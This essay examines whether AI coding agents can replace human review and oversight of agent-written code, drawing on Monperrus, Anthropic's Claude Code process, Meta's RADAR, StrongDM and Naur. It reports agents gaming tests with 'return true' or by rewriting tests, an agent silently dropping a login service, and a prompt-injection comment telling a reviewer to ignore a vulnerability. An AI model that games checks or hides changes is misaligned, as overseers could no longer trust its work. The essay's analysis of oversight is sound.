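# Whether AI agents can take over human oversight of AI-written code, and what that would imply for automating other work

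## Code review and the two claims in dispute

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Software companies have practised it for about fifty years. Until recently both author and reviewer were people, but coding agents have changed that. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat these steps until a task is done. Anthropic's Claude models now write roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

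Agents increasingly review code as well as write it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% said theirs have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the 47% is better evidence that the practice is growing than of exactly how common it is.

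This shift has led to two claims. The first is that agents can replace the people who check agent-written code. The second is that, if they can, most other cognitive work can also be automated. The strength of both claims depends on what checking involves, and one small code change is enough to illustrate most of it.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company runs a web application whose customers sign in through one of three outside services. The application's source code, tests and settings together make up its codebase. Some customers ask to sign in with their accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An employee records the request as an "issue", a short ticket that describes what the customers want and how to tell when the work is finished.

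A coding agent can then do the work. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) gives sample instructions for such a task. The agent must read the issue, do only what it describes, leave certain sensitive parts of the codebase alone, and work on a "branch", a separate line of changes that does not affect the live product. It must then run the project's automated tests, which are small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Here, a test might submit a valid login and confirm that the customer's account page opens. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again.

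When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes through checks and approval before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows the description, the automated test results, and the "diff", which marks the altered lines. The reviewer comments on the diff, asks for corrections and eventually approves the change. Someone then merges it, the company releases the new version to customers, and engineers watch for problems. If they find any, they can revert (undo) the change.

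Osmani also imagines how this task could go wrong. The sign-in page has room for only three buttons, so the agent adds GitHub and, without reporting it, drops an existing service that customers wanted. The tests may still pass, either because none covered the dropped service or because the agent rewrote the one that did. To spot the mistake, a reviewer has to know what the company meant by the request. A human reviewer may know this or may be too rushed to apply it, and a second agent may also know it if someone has supplied the context.

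### From Fagan's inspections to modern review

Code review began as a much more formal process than a colleague reading a diff. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used on designs and code. About four people took part: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the material alone. At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, talked through every piece of logic while the others pointed out errors. The moderator recorded and classified each error, and nobody looked for solutions, because the meeting was "just to find errors". The author made the corrections afterwards, and the moderator checked them. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

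Fagan argued that this effort saved money because correcting an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than correcting it in the last half of the process. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements caught 82% of the errors found by the end of the program's first six months in use. That was one small program, and Fagan cautioned that IBM's figures would not hold in every situation. The procedure was slow. For systems software, Fagan planned on about 150 lines of code an hour, in sessions of at most two hours.

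In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck says that hardly anyone kept up formal review, and that teams dropped its roles and checklists but kept the central idea that other people see problems the author cannot. Open-source projects then gave review another justification, because their maintainers receive changes from strangers they have no reason to trust. Beck concedes that the lighter practice was already under strain before agents arrived. Pull requests sat for days, reviewers skimmed, and Beck approved some changes without having time to understand them.

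In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird asked Microsoft's staff what they wanted from the lighter form of code review. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at work, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The programmers' most common top reason for review was finding defects (44%), followed by improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as making it more readable or following the team's conventions (39%). Only 8% gave passing on knowledge as their top reason, and 9% gave keeping the team aware of changes, but each was among the top three reasons for 38%. Some programmers also valued review as a source of better solutions or a way to spread ownership of the code.

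The comments did not match the ranking. Only 14% concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six of the 570 comments dealt with high-level problems and five with security. These counts don't measure the comments' value, since one that stops a security hole may matter more than fifty about naming. Still, Bacchelli and Bird concluded that review at Microsoft found fewer and shallower defects than practitioners there expected.

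Their explanation was that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and reviewers often lacked it. Of the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know a file give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. Agents therefore have to meet a lower human standard on defects than the reputation of code review suggests. But some of the benefits of review come from what the reviewer learns, and a team in which only agents read the changes would have to get those benefits some other way.

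Agents have also removed the speed advantage that human review relied on. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that junior engineers used to take longer to write code than their senior colleagues took to read it, so reviewers could keep up without any special arrangements. An agent produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. At Fagan's rate, a team of four would spend nearly seven hours in meetings to review those thousand lines, not counting preparation.

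### The parts of oversight

Reviewing a change is one part of oversight, which is the whole work of keeping software acceptable. The sign-in example contains at least four other parts. Somebody has to set goals, which here means deciding that GitHub sign-in is worth having before the agent starts. Somebody also has to judge the architecture, the lasting design decisions that make later changes easy or hard. If every sign-in service has its own tangled code, the fifth will be harder to add than the fourth, even though each change looked fine when it was added.

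Deciding whether to ship is also a separate task, because correct and well-designed code may still not deserve release. Anthropic's Cat Wu told the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that new features go to the company's own employees first and reach the public only if enough of those employees keep using them. A reviewer can't tell from a diff whether people will keep using a feature. Finally, if the release locks customers out of their accounts, some person or company has to answer for it.

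People on opposite sides of the argument often have different parts of code review in mind. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can serve every stated purpose of review, but keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, is much warier of unread code, and wants engineers to decide whether a fix is the right approach, confirm that it is sound, approve it and take responsibility for the consequences, while agents do the investigating, coding and testing. The two disagree about whether a person must approve a routine bug fix, but largely agree about new architecture.

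Anthropic's Claude Code team splits review between people and agents according to which part of the codebase a change affects. Wu told Willison that named "code owners" review every change to the most critical parts by hand, while an agent increasingly does the whole review for changes to the outer layers. A company can therefore truthfully say "agents review our code" even if people still control everything its engineers consider dangerous.

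### Shapiro's levels

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale that has become a common way to describe how far a team has gone. He modelled it on the levels of driving automation that an American road-safety regulator uses for cars. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) lists its six levels, numbered from zero, as follows.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person and the AI do |
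|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | The person writes the code; the AI completes lines or supplies snippets to paste in |
| 1 | The coding intern | The AI writes unimportant pieces; the person reviews all of them |
| 2 | The junior developer | The two work as a pair; the person still reviews every line |
| 3 | The developer | The AI writes most of the code; the person reviews full time |
| 4 | The engineering team | The person works on specifications and plans, as a manager would; agents do the work |
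| 5 | The dark software factory | Specifications go in and software comes out; nobody reads the code |

The last name refers to robot factories that run with the lights off. Shapiro based the ladder on watching companies adopt AI, so it is more a vocabulary than a set of measurements, and it covers only some parts of oversight. The dispute over replacing human reviewers concerns the move from level 3, where a person's reading speed limits everything, to level 5, where no person reads the code.

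At least one team, StrongDM's AI group, has adopted the rule that humans must neither write nor review its code. Justin McCarthy (2026) announced the rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The group's three members build software that manages users' access to other services. If agents write both the program and its tests, they can make the tests too easy. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the group addresses this problem with "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish. The group often stores these outside the codebase, where the agents that write the code cannot see them. It also had agents build imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, so that simulated users could run through thousands of scenarios an hour.

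Willison visited StrongDM in October 2025 and found the work convincing. But a demonstration is weaker evidence than a few years of customer use, and people still designed the system of tests and looked for ways to make the agents more effective. It is less clear who is responsible for the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, and nobody at StrongDM did.

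### The replacement claim and the extension claim

The replacement claim is that agents can take over the work people now do to oversee agent-written code. The extension claim is that agents that can oversee code could also do most other cognitive work. The start-up Mechanize has defended the extension claim in an essay.

A person can accept either claim and reject the other. The extension claim is conditional, so someone who thinks today's agents are poor reviewers can still accept it and expect much office work to become automatable once agents improve. Someone else may grant that agents can oversee code but deny that this is much evidence about law, medicine or management.

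The main reason for that denial is that software is unusually easy to check. A program runs on demand, a test gives its result in seconds, and engineers can undo many bad changes the same day. StrongDM could copy the services around its product and test against the copies. Nobody can rehearse a corporate merger or a course of chemotherapy thousands of times an hour. Osmani holds that a team can give agents only as much autonomy as it can easily and reliably verify. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, goes further, treating the level of autonomy as a property of the codebase, independent of the developer and the model. If Phoenix is right, agents may succeed at overseeing code largely because of the checks that engineers have built around it, and those checks would not carry over to a hospital or a court.

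Agents that handled all of oversight would be much stronger evidence for the extension claim than agents that only approve routine pull requests. Finding a wrong condition in a line of code is a narrow skill, and the result can be checked quickly. Judging whether a design will still serve in three years, or whether customers want a feature at all, is closer to the work of planners and executives, who also wait a long time to learn whether they were right. Even agents that handled all of oversight would only show ability. A capable agent does not remove the need for a named person where the law requires one to answer for a decision, as Monperrus expects it to for some code.

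## The case that agents can replace human reviewers

In June 2026 Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published what he believes is the first paper to argue that agents should completely displace compulsory human code review. He opposes the rule, common in professional teams, that a colleague must approve each change before it merges. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, that companies cannot keep having people check all the code that agents write, and that human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. He ran no new study and drew on earlier evidence, much of it about systems weaker than today's agents, so his case depends mainly on its reasoning.

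### The argument against compulsory review

Monperrus takes the purposes of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that human reviewers have a weak record of finding defects and comment mostly on surface matters. An agent, he says, can read the full file, the tests, the history of every function the change touches and the project's documentation, as well as the diff that a person reads. It can also write and test a fix where a person would leave a comment, and it can work at any hour without tiring.

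Style is the easiest purpose to hand over, because automatic formatters already handle layout and agents can extend this to naming and documentation. To share knowledge, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change merges, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks. He admits that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. He doesn't argue separately for team awareness. An explanation informs only the people who read it, and according to InfoQ, Anthropic's Claude Code team already says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

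Monperrus's main evidence of agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the codebase, and succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests. GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of the tasks in early trials, and the best agents now resolve more than 80%. These tasks don't test a reviewer's ability to notice unreported faults, because each issue already describes the fault to be repaired. Monperrus relies for that on research from 2022 and 2023, in which language models' review comments were about as good as trained reviewers' on a significant part of the test cases. Current agents are far more capable than those models, so the studies probably understate his case, but they don't measure how many faults today's agents miss.

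Most companies that adopt coding agents start by requiring a person to approve whatever an agent writes. Monperrus calls this a dead end, partly because he thinks the approval means little. He argues that agent-written code looks plausible and consistent even where it is wrong, and that reading it properly takes more effort than most reviewers will make, so they approve a change because it looks right and the tests pass. This may well be true, but the source he cites is a 2015 article about code review at Microsoft, published long before agents wrote any code there.

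His other reason, volume, has better evidence. Anthropic's main shared codebase took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. Few companies produce code at that rate, but companies outside AI face the pressure too. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used work records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as support for the view that developers can no longer read code as fast as firms produce it.

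Monperrus rejects merging fewer changes as a response because it would give up the productivity that agents bring. He would have an independent agent review each change, with people stepping in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change passes a set risk threshold. The argument from volume applies even to excellent human reviewers, because they too would fall behind.

He notes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and that authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. Review also causes friction, and newcomers to open-source projects sometimes leave after harsh criticism. Companies put up with this because review caught defects. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before.

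Suppose a human review costs *c*, the reviewer has a probability *p* of catching a fault that the agents missed, and such a fault would cost the company *L* on average. If defects are all that matters, human review is worth having only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For example, if a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches a fault the agents missed in one change out of 500, such faults must cost more than $25,000 on average to justify human review.

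Those figures are invented, and Monperrus supplies no real ones. He says that compulsory review has already stopped being worthwhile for companies, but nobody can check that without estimates of *p* and *L*. The inequality does explain why he keeps human approval for high-risk changes, since a very large *L* can justify a review even when the reviewer rarely finds anything.

### Objections and exceptions

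An agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, whereas an unsure person would usually speak up. Monperrus would require several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change merges, and would train reviewing agents to report when they don't know. He also accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security hole it tends to write, and recommends using specialised security models to check for them. Requiring agreement and adding security models help only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

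Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a comment in the code might tell the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. He also concedes that human reviewers don't face this problem, and he asks companies to treat it as a serious threat. The problem matters most for open-source projects, where strangers submit changes, yet he expects agent review to clear those projects' backlogs.

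Two further objections are that only people can judge whether a change fits the architecture, and that only people can weigh its ethical consequences and answer for them. Monperrus replies that neither task belongs in the review of individual pull requests. He argues that teams should protect the architecture through design documents and separate design reviews, and should consider privacy or fairness when they set requirements and again after release. Bacchelli and Bird's study gives this reply some support, since only six of its 570 comments dealt with high-level problems. But the reply moves the human judgment to another stage without showing that agents can supply it, so Monperrus's case for replacing human oversight is much weaker than his case for replacing human code review.

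Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient for bug fixes, small features, refactoring and updates to outside components. He keeps a role for people in high-risk, architectural and regulated code, and in changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last exception may be larger than it looks. In the sign-in example, an agent that didn't know customers wanted the third login service would have no reason to report uncertainty about dropping it.

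### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Anthropic's Claude Code team already works roughly as Monperrus recommends. Wang wrote the account of its process with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Addy Osmani, who has warned against unread code. They consider "did a human read the code?" a poor guide to risk, and ask instead what could go wrong with a change and which check is most likely to catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. If that person is the engineer who asked Claude for the change, no one else has looked at it. Beck's central idea is that other people see problems the author cannot, and here agents would have to see them instead.

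The sign-in change shows how the process would work. An engineer, or a Claude session in the workplace chat program Slack, starts it. Claude gets a way to check its work, such as tests or a screenshot to compare with the design. It builds the program, then runs the tests and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation, so it is less likely to share the first agent's assumptions. If the design showed four sign-in buttons, the screenshot could reveal the missing one before anyone opened a pull request.

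Once the pull request is open, automated checks run on every platform the product supports, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents also search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees only the surviving findings, ranked by severity. Voting removes false alarms but can't recover a bug that none of the searching agents reported. All of these agents are Claude models. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post by a developer who goes by paddo (2026), treats this as the main gap in the process. Other agents review security separately, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

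A classifier, here a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether zero, one or two people must approve a change. According to paddo, changes to billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The auto-updater is probably included because it installs new versions on users' machines, so a fault there could stop Anthropic from sending out the repair. Likewise, an agent that could freely edit the automated checks could weaken the process that should catch its mistakes.

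Wu told Willison that the team took more than six months to reach this point. At first people reviewed everything. The team then dropped the requirement for particular files once it judged that the agents were catching 100% of the issues there. That figure can only cover issues that somebody knew about. Once people stop reading those files, they won't notice a fault that the agents miss until it causes trouble.

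The team adds each pull request that caused an incident to a set of test cases and runs new models on the whole set before adopting them. It also drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score, according to paddo.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs engineering for Claude Code, still wants lawyers to judge legal risk, specialists to review security-sensitive code, and designers and product managers to supply taste. Claude handles style, most bugs and the writing of tests. Fung expects this division of work, current as of June 2026, to shift as models improve.

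Approved changes enter a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest version of the codebase and runs the checks again, because two changes that pass separately can fail together. The team puts new features behind a "flag", a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release, and Anthropic's employees use them first. New versions then go out on a "latest" channel and later on a "stable" one. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can fix the fault, switch the feature off or revert the change. If the missing sign-in button got this far, an employee who used that service would probably notice it the same day.

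Wang defends this design by arguing that every layer misses some problems, but few get past all the layers, and a fast reversal fixes the rest. Reversal works better for a missing button than for a security hole, because engineers can restore a button in minutes but can't retrieve leaked customer data.

### Fifty rounds in one night

One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, InfoQ reports. In each round, the reviewing agent reports problems, the authoring agent changes the code, and the reviewer reads the result. In response, the team capped reviews at three rounds, after which the reviewer asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo.

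Work by the AI company Imbue (2026) suggests one reason why these loops may not settle. When Imbue passed the findings of an agent's review to a second agent for fixing, the second agent often changed more than the finding called for and broke working code. Imbue calls this overreach. In one trial, an agent's rework of part of Ansible, a program for managing large numbers of computers, scored 16 out of 17. Anthropic's review tool then reported a memory leak, a typing mistake and some unused code. Imbue gave the fixing agent either the full comments, at more than 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that more detail encouraged overreach.

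If each repair introduces a new fault, an agent reviewer can keep making correct reports without bringing the change any closer to release. Reviewing old code can also add work, and InfoQ mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. A person who reads a colleague's pull request usually leaves old problems for later, but the Claude Code team had to give the agent a rule to do the same. A program can enforce that simple rule, so the episode is better evidence that people still had to design the process than that they have to take part in it.

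### What the revert figures can show

Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Reverts are the most visible sign of failure, so this drop is evidence against the fear that quality must collapse when agents write and review code at this speed.

These before-and-after figures are much weaker evidence about the cause. Anthropic's models improved during 2026, so Claude may have written better code. People were still approving the riskier changes. The mix of changes may also have shifted toward small, safe ones, which would lower the share reverted even if the hard ones failed as often as before. To isolate the effect of agent review, the team would have to randomly assign similar changes to review by agents alone or by agents and a person, and compare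 the results.

The revert rate is also an incomplete measure of faults. Wang describes three responses to a fault: correcting it with another change, switching off its flag, and reverting. Only the last is clearly a revert, so a team that came to rely more on flags could report fewer reverts with no fewer faults. Later changes may also have had fewer reverts because there was less time for their faults to appear. When the post was published on 15 October, a change merged on 1 June had been in the code for four and a half months, and one merged on 1 September for about six weeks. This difference would bias the comparison unless the team counted only reverts within a fixed period after each merge.

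The number of reverted changes can also rise while their share falls. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, or 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, or 60. Users would have met slightly more faults, although each change was less likely to be faulty. The real totals could have risen or fallen, since both published figures are minimums.

Some faults take a long time to recognize. In April 2026, before the comparison began, Anthropic's *An update on Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explained why some users had found Claude's answers getting worse. After investigating for about a month, the company had traced the complaints to three changes. One altered how much reasoning the model did by default, another was meant to save computation but discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to be less wordy. Faults like these enter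 the revert count only after somebody connects the complaints to a particular change.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a narrower form of automation, a system called RADAR that combines fixed rules, a risk score, review by a language model and conventional automated checks. RADAR approves and merges changes of low to medium complexity and sends riskier ones to people. It has merged hundreds of thousands of changes. Meta reverted them a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selected these changes because they looked safe, so they should have had a better record whoever reviewed them.

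When Meta relaxed the limit on risk from the 25th percentile to the 50th, RADAR handled more changes, and the paper reports no loss of safety. This is good evidence that many changes people had been reviewing didn't need a human reviewer, which is what Monperrus says about routine work. It doesn't show how well agents would do on the riskier half.

Anthropic sells the kind of tool that its figures describe, and its public position has changed quickly. When it launched its Code Review product in March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". The product at first increased scrutiny inside the company, where the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. By November, Anthropic also offered automated approval. With its *Claude Ship*, a customer writes a policy, Claude approves routine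 changes that the policy allows, and people named by the customer approve the rest.

Anthropic suggests that customers start in an "observe mode", in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, and enforce those decisions once they match the human reviewers'. But matching the reviewers doesn't show that the decisions are correct. If Monperrus is right that reviewers approve agent-written code with little scrutiny, an agent could match them by doing the same. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the company warns the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

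### A factory where nobody reads the code

The Claude Code team still sends its riskiest changes to people. StrongDM's AI group forbids human review altogether, and it learned early on that ordinary tests could not justify such a rule. StrongDM says its agents made little progress until the group added tests, and that they soon began to take shortcuts, such as writing "return true". If a test checks whether a function grants access to an authorised employee, a function that contains only "return true" passes, but it also grants access to everyone else. An agent can also cheat by rewriting a test to match faulty code.

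The group's hidden scenarios prevent both tricks, because an agent that can't see a scenario can't edit it or write code that satisfies only its exact wording. Machine-learning researchers use the same safeguard when they hold back part of their data during training and then test the model on it.

The group also replaced pass or fail with a score it calls "satisfaction", which Willison explains is the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model makes that judgment. Stanford Law School objects that the same class of technology both writes the code and decides whether it works.

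An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the group runs 200 scenarios 50 times each, and the judging model accepts 9,950 of the 10,000 runs, for a satisfaction score of 99.5%. The 50 failures might be scattered accidents, or they might all come from one scenario that fails every time, such as revoking a former employee's access. In a product that controls access, a failure like that would be far more serious than a reader would guess from the score.

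Jay Taylor created the copies of Slack, Okta and other services by having the group's agents work from each service's public technical documentation. Taylor also aimed to make the copies fully compatible with the widely used programs that connect to the real services. The group can use the copies to test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. But the copies can reproduce only behaviour that the documentation or those programs reveal, and real services sometimes behave in ways that can't be predicted from either.

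StrongDM's group says that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on model use for each human engineer. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Monperrus argues that agents can review code at lower cost than people, which is easy to believe when one agent reads one diff. StrongDM's spending also covers writing the code, but it suggests that checking software well enough that no person needs to read the code may take much more computing than one agent's review.

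There is little public evidence that the method works. Willison saw a persuasive demonstration but does not report defect or revert rates. The group has released one substantial program, a store for agents' conversation histories. Outsiders can inspect its code, which is about 32,000 lines long, but at Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, a team would need more than 200 hours of meetings.

Customers who want assurance have little else to rely on. Stanford Law School points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and that it is unclear who would be liable for a fault that no person saw: the engineers who designed the system, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. Standard software contracts disclaim most liability anyway, and their wording has hardly changed since people wrote and reviewed every line of code.

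StrongDM still uses people, but only to specify what the software should do and to correct the system as a whole. Much depends on how thoroughly the scenarios describe what customers need. If one scenario had a customer sign in through the dropped login service, the faulty change would fail without anyone reading the code. If nobody had thought to include that customer, the agents could remove the button, pass every scenario and release the change.

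## The case that people must keep understanding the code

Critics of leaving code unread think people learn what a program has to do, and why, by working closely on it, and that a company loses this knowledge once its engineers stop reading the code. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program is essentially the understanding its programmers have of it. Two years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued that automation leaves people with the hardest interventions while removing the practice that prepared them to intervene. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that people must be able to understand software because machines cannot be held responsible for it. These arguments are distinct, so refuting one may not refute the others.

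### Naur and the theory in programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur argues that programmers mainly build a "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world. He rejects the common view that they produce a text made up of code and its documentation. He takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something intelligently and also explain it, answer questions about it and defend it. Naur's term is close to today's "mental model", a person's working understanding of how a system behaves and why its builders made it that way.

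A programmer with a theory of the sign-in page could say which customers each button serves and why the limit is three buttons, perhaps because a fourth would push the password box off a small phone's screen. Given the request for GitHub sign-in, the programmer would also see how to fit it in, for instance by reusing the fold-out menu that the page already has for languages.

Documents can record much of the explanation and some of the justification. Naur thinks they cannot give someone the ability to fit in a new request, because that ability depends on noticing that the request resembles something the program already does. Written rules don't remove the need for this judgment, because applying them also takes judgment, and any rules for applying them would have the same problem.

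His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. A group of programmers, Group A, wrote it, and Group B had to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from Group A. But in several major cases Group B proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation already described better ways to make the changes. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without Group A's guidance, Naur could still see the original structure, but unstructured additions had made it useless.

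Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He thought a new team could not fully rebuild the theory from documents, and would often do better to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. His evidence was a couple of industry cases with no controlled comparison, but many programmers who have inherited an old codebase would recognise what happened to Group B.

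Agents make his argument more pressing. A new agent session starts roughly where Group B did, with the text of the program but without the experience of designing it. If agents wrote the program from the start, there may be no Group A to ask. People also learn less when agents write the code. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature that took 50,000 lines of agent-written code. The engineer had to rebuild the context by reading, whereas an engineer who writes code by hand learns the context and discovers awkward cases while writing. Osmani points out that teams also used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's diffs.

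### Explanations on demand

Anthropic answers that people can ask an agent. Fung writes that asking "Who made this change?" is no longer enough on the Claude Code team, because Claude assists with every pull request. Engineers instead work out what they need to know, such as the cause of a fault or the context of a decision, and ask Claude.

The team has drawn a stronger conclusion, which InfoQ made its headline, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code and nobody needs to. There is a good case for the first claim. Even before agents arrived, no single person understood all of a large system. Engineers changed jobs and forgot things, and the Microsoft reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied often didn't understand the changes they were reviewing. An agent can read far more of a codebase in an hour than a newcomer can in a week, and it can test its explanation of the code by running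 the program.

Naur's definition supports this reply, because he follows Ryle in describing a theory as the ability to explain the program, justify it and modify it well. An agent that reliably did all three would have the theory in the sense that matters for maintaining the program, whatever goes on inside the model. We would then need evidence about design quality to tell whether agents can modify large systems well for years, and the failures Naur described in human teams can't settle that.

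But an agent can't look up a reason that nobody recorded. It can run the page to see what the three-button limit does. If the designer chose three because of small phones and never wrote that down, the agent can only guess why, and a plausible guess reads just like a recorded reason. Somebody also has to ask the agent for an explanation. In the sign-in example, the engineer doesn't know that the agent has dropped a service, so has no reason to ask about it.

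claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, makes a related criticism. The anonymous blogger accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding, but considers "we don't think anyone needs to" a much stronger claim. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team needs a way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong, and the blogger didn't find one in InfoQ's report. The post mentions a case in which a model gave a neat answer about closing users' issue reports, and the answer was wrong in a way that mattered to those users. The fear is that agents' code, fixes and explanations could all agree with each other while the product drifts away from what people expect. This is a reasonable worry, but the blogger worked from a news report and offers no evidence that Claude Code has drifted.

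The two sides may be closer than they appear. Naur required a team to hold the theory of a program between its members, but he didn't require any one person to know everything. Anthropic still has code owners who review changes to the most critical parts of Claude Code by hand, so some people presumably understand those parts well. The disagreement is about the outer layers, where there may be whole regions of code that no human understands.

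That could easily happen without anybody choosing it. Cat Wu told Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that works in the company's chat channels, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Her example of a standing instruction for it was to fix every reported bug and alert the engineer who last touched that part of the codebase. After enough of these fixes, the last engineer to touch a file may know only what an agent wrote in the pull request description.

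### Bainbridge's ironies

An engineer can tolerate that while the automation works, but Bainbridge was concerned with what happens when it fails. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly discusses industrial plants, such as chemical works, where computers had taken over most of the control and operators watched the instruments. Designers automated these plants partly because they considered people unreliable, yet they left people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tended to be the difficult ones.

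The operator in such a plant has to notice that something is wrong and take over. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency can't prepare this way, and also needs more skill than usual because the situation is already abnormal.

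Watching is no easier, since experiments Bainbridge cited found that even motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. She saw a deeper problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An engineer who skims a thousand-line diff and checks that the page loads is in much the same position.

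Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Most senior engineers who supervise coding agents today also learned by writing code themselves. Their successors may not, and researchers have begun to measure this loss of skill in experiments.

Stanford Law School considers the greatest risk of factories like StrongDM's to be that when agent-written code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. It grants that such code may turn out better than human code. But if a fault locks every customer out of an application and the agents' first few repairs fail, the engineer on call has to solve an unusually hard problem in code that no person has read.

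Better agents could make the problem worse. Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, imagines someone reviewing 200 agent-written pull requests a week. If one in 20 is faulty, a careful reviewer finds about ten faults a week and has good reason to keep looking. If one in 500 is faulty, the reviewer finds one every two and a half weeks and learns to expect none. Randall concludes that "improving the model degrades the review", but wonders whether this matters once 499 changes in 500 are sound. It does if the remaining fault is harmful enough. Bainbridge similarly suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

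An engineer who doesn't understand a software fault can often revert to an earlier version of the code, whereas a chemical plant operator can't easily undo a reactor's overheating. The engineer can also ask a different model to investigate. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies best to damage that a revert can't repair and to faults that every available agent has failed to resolve.

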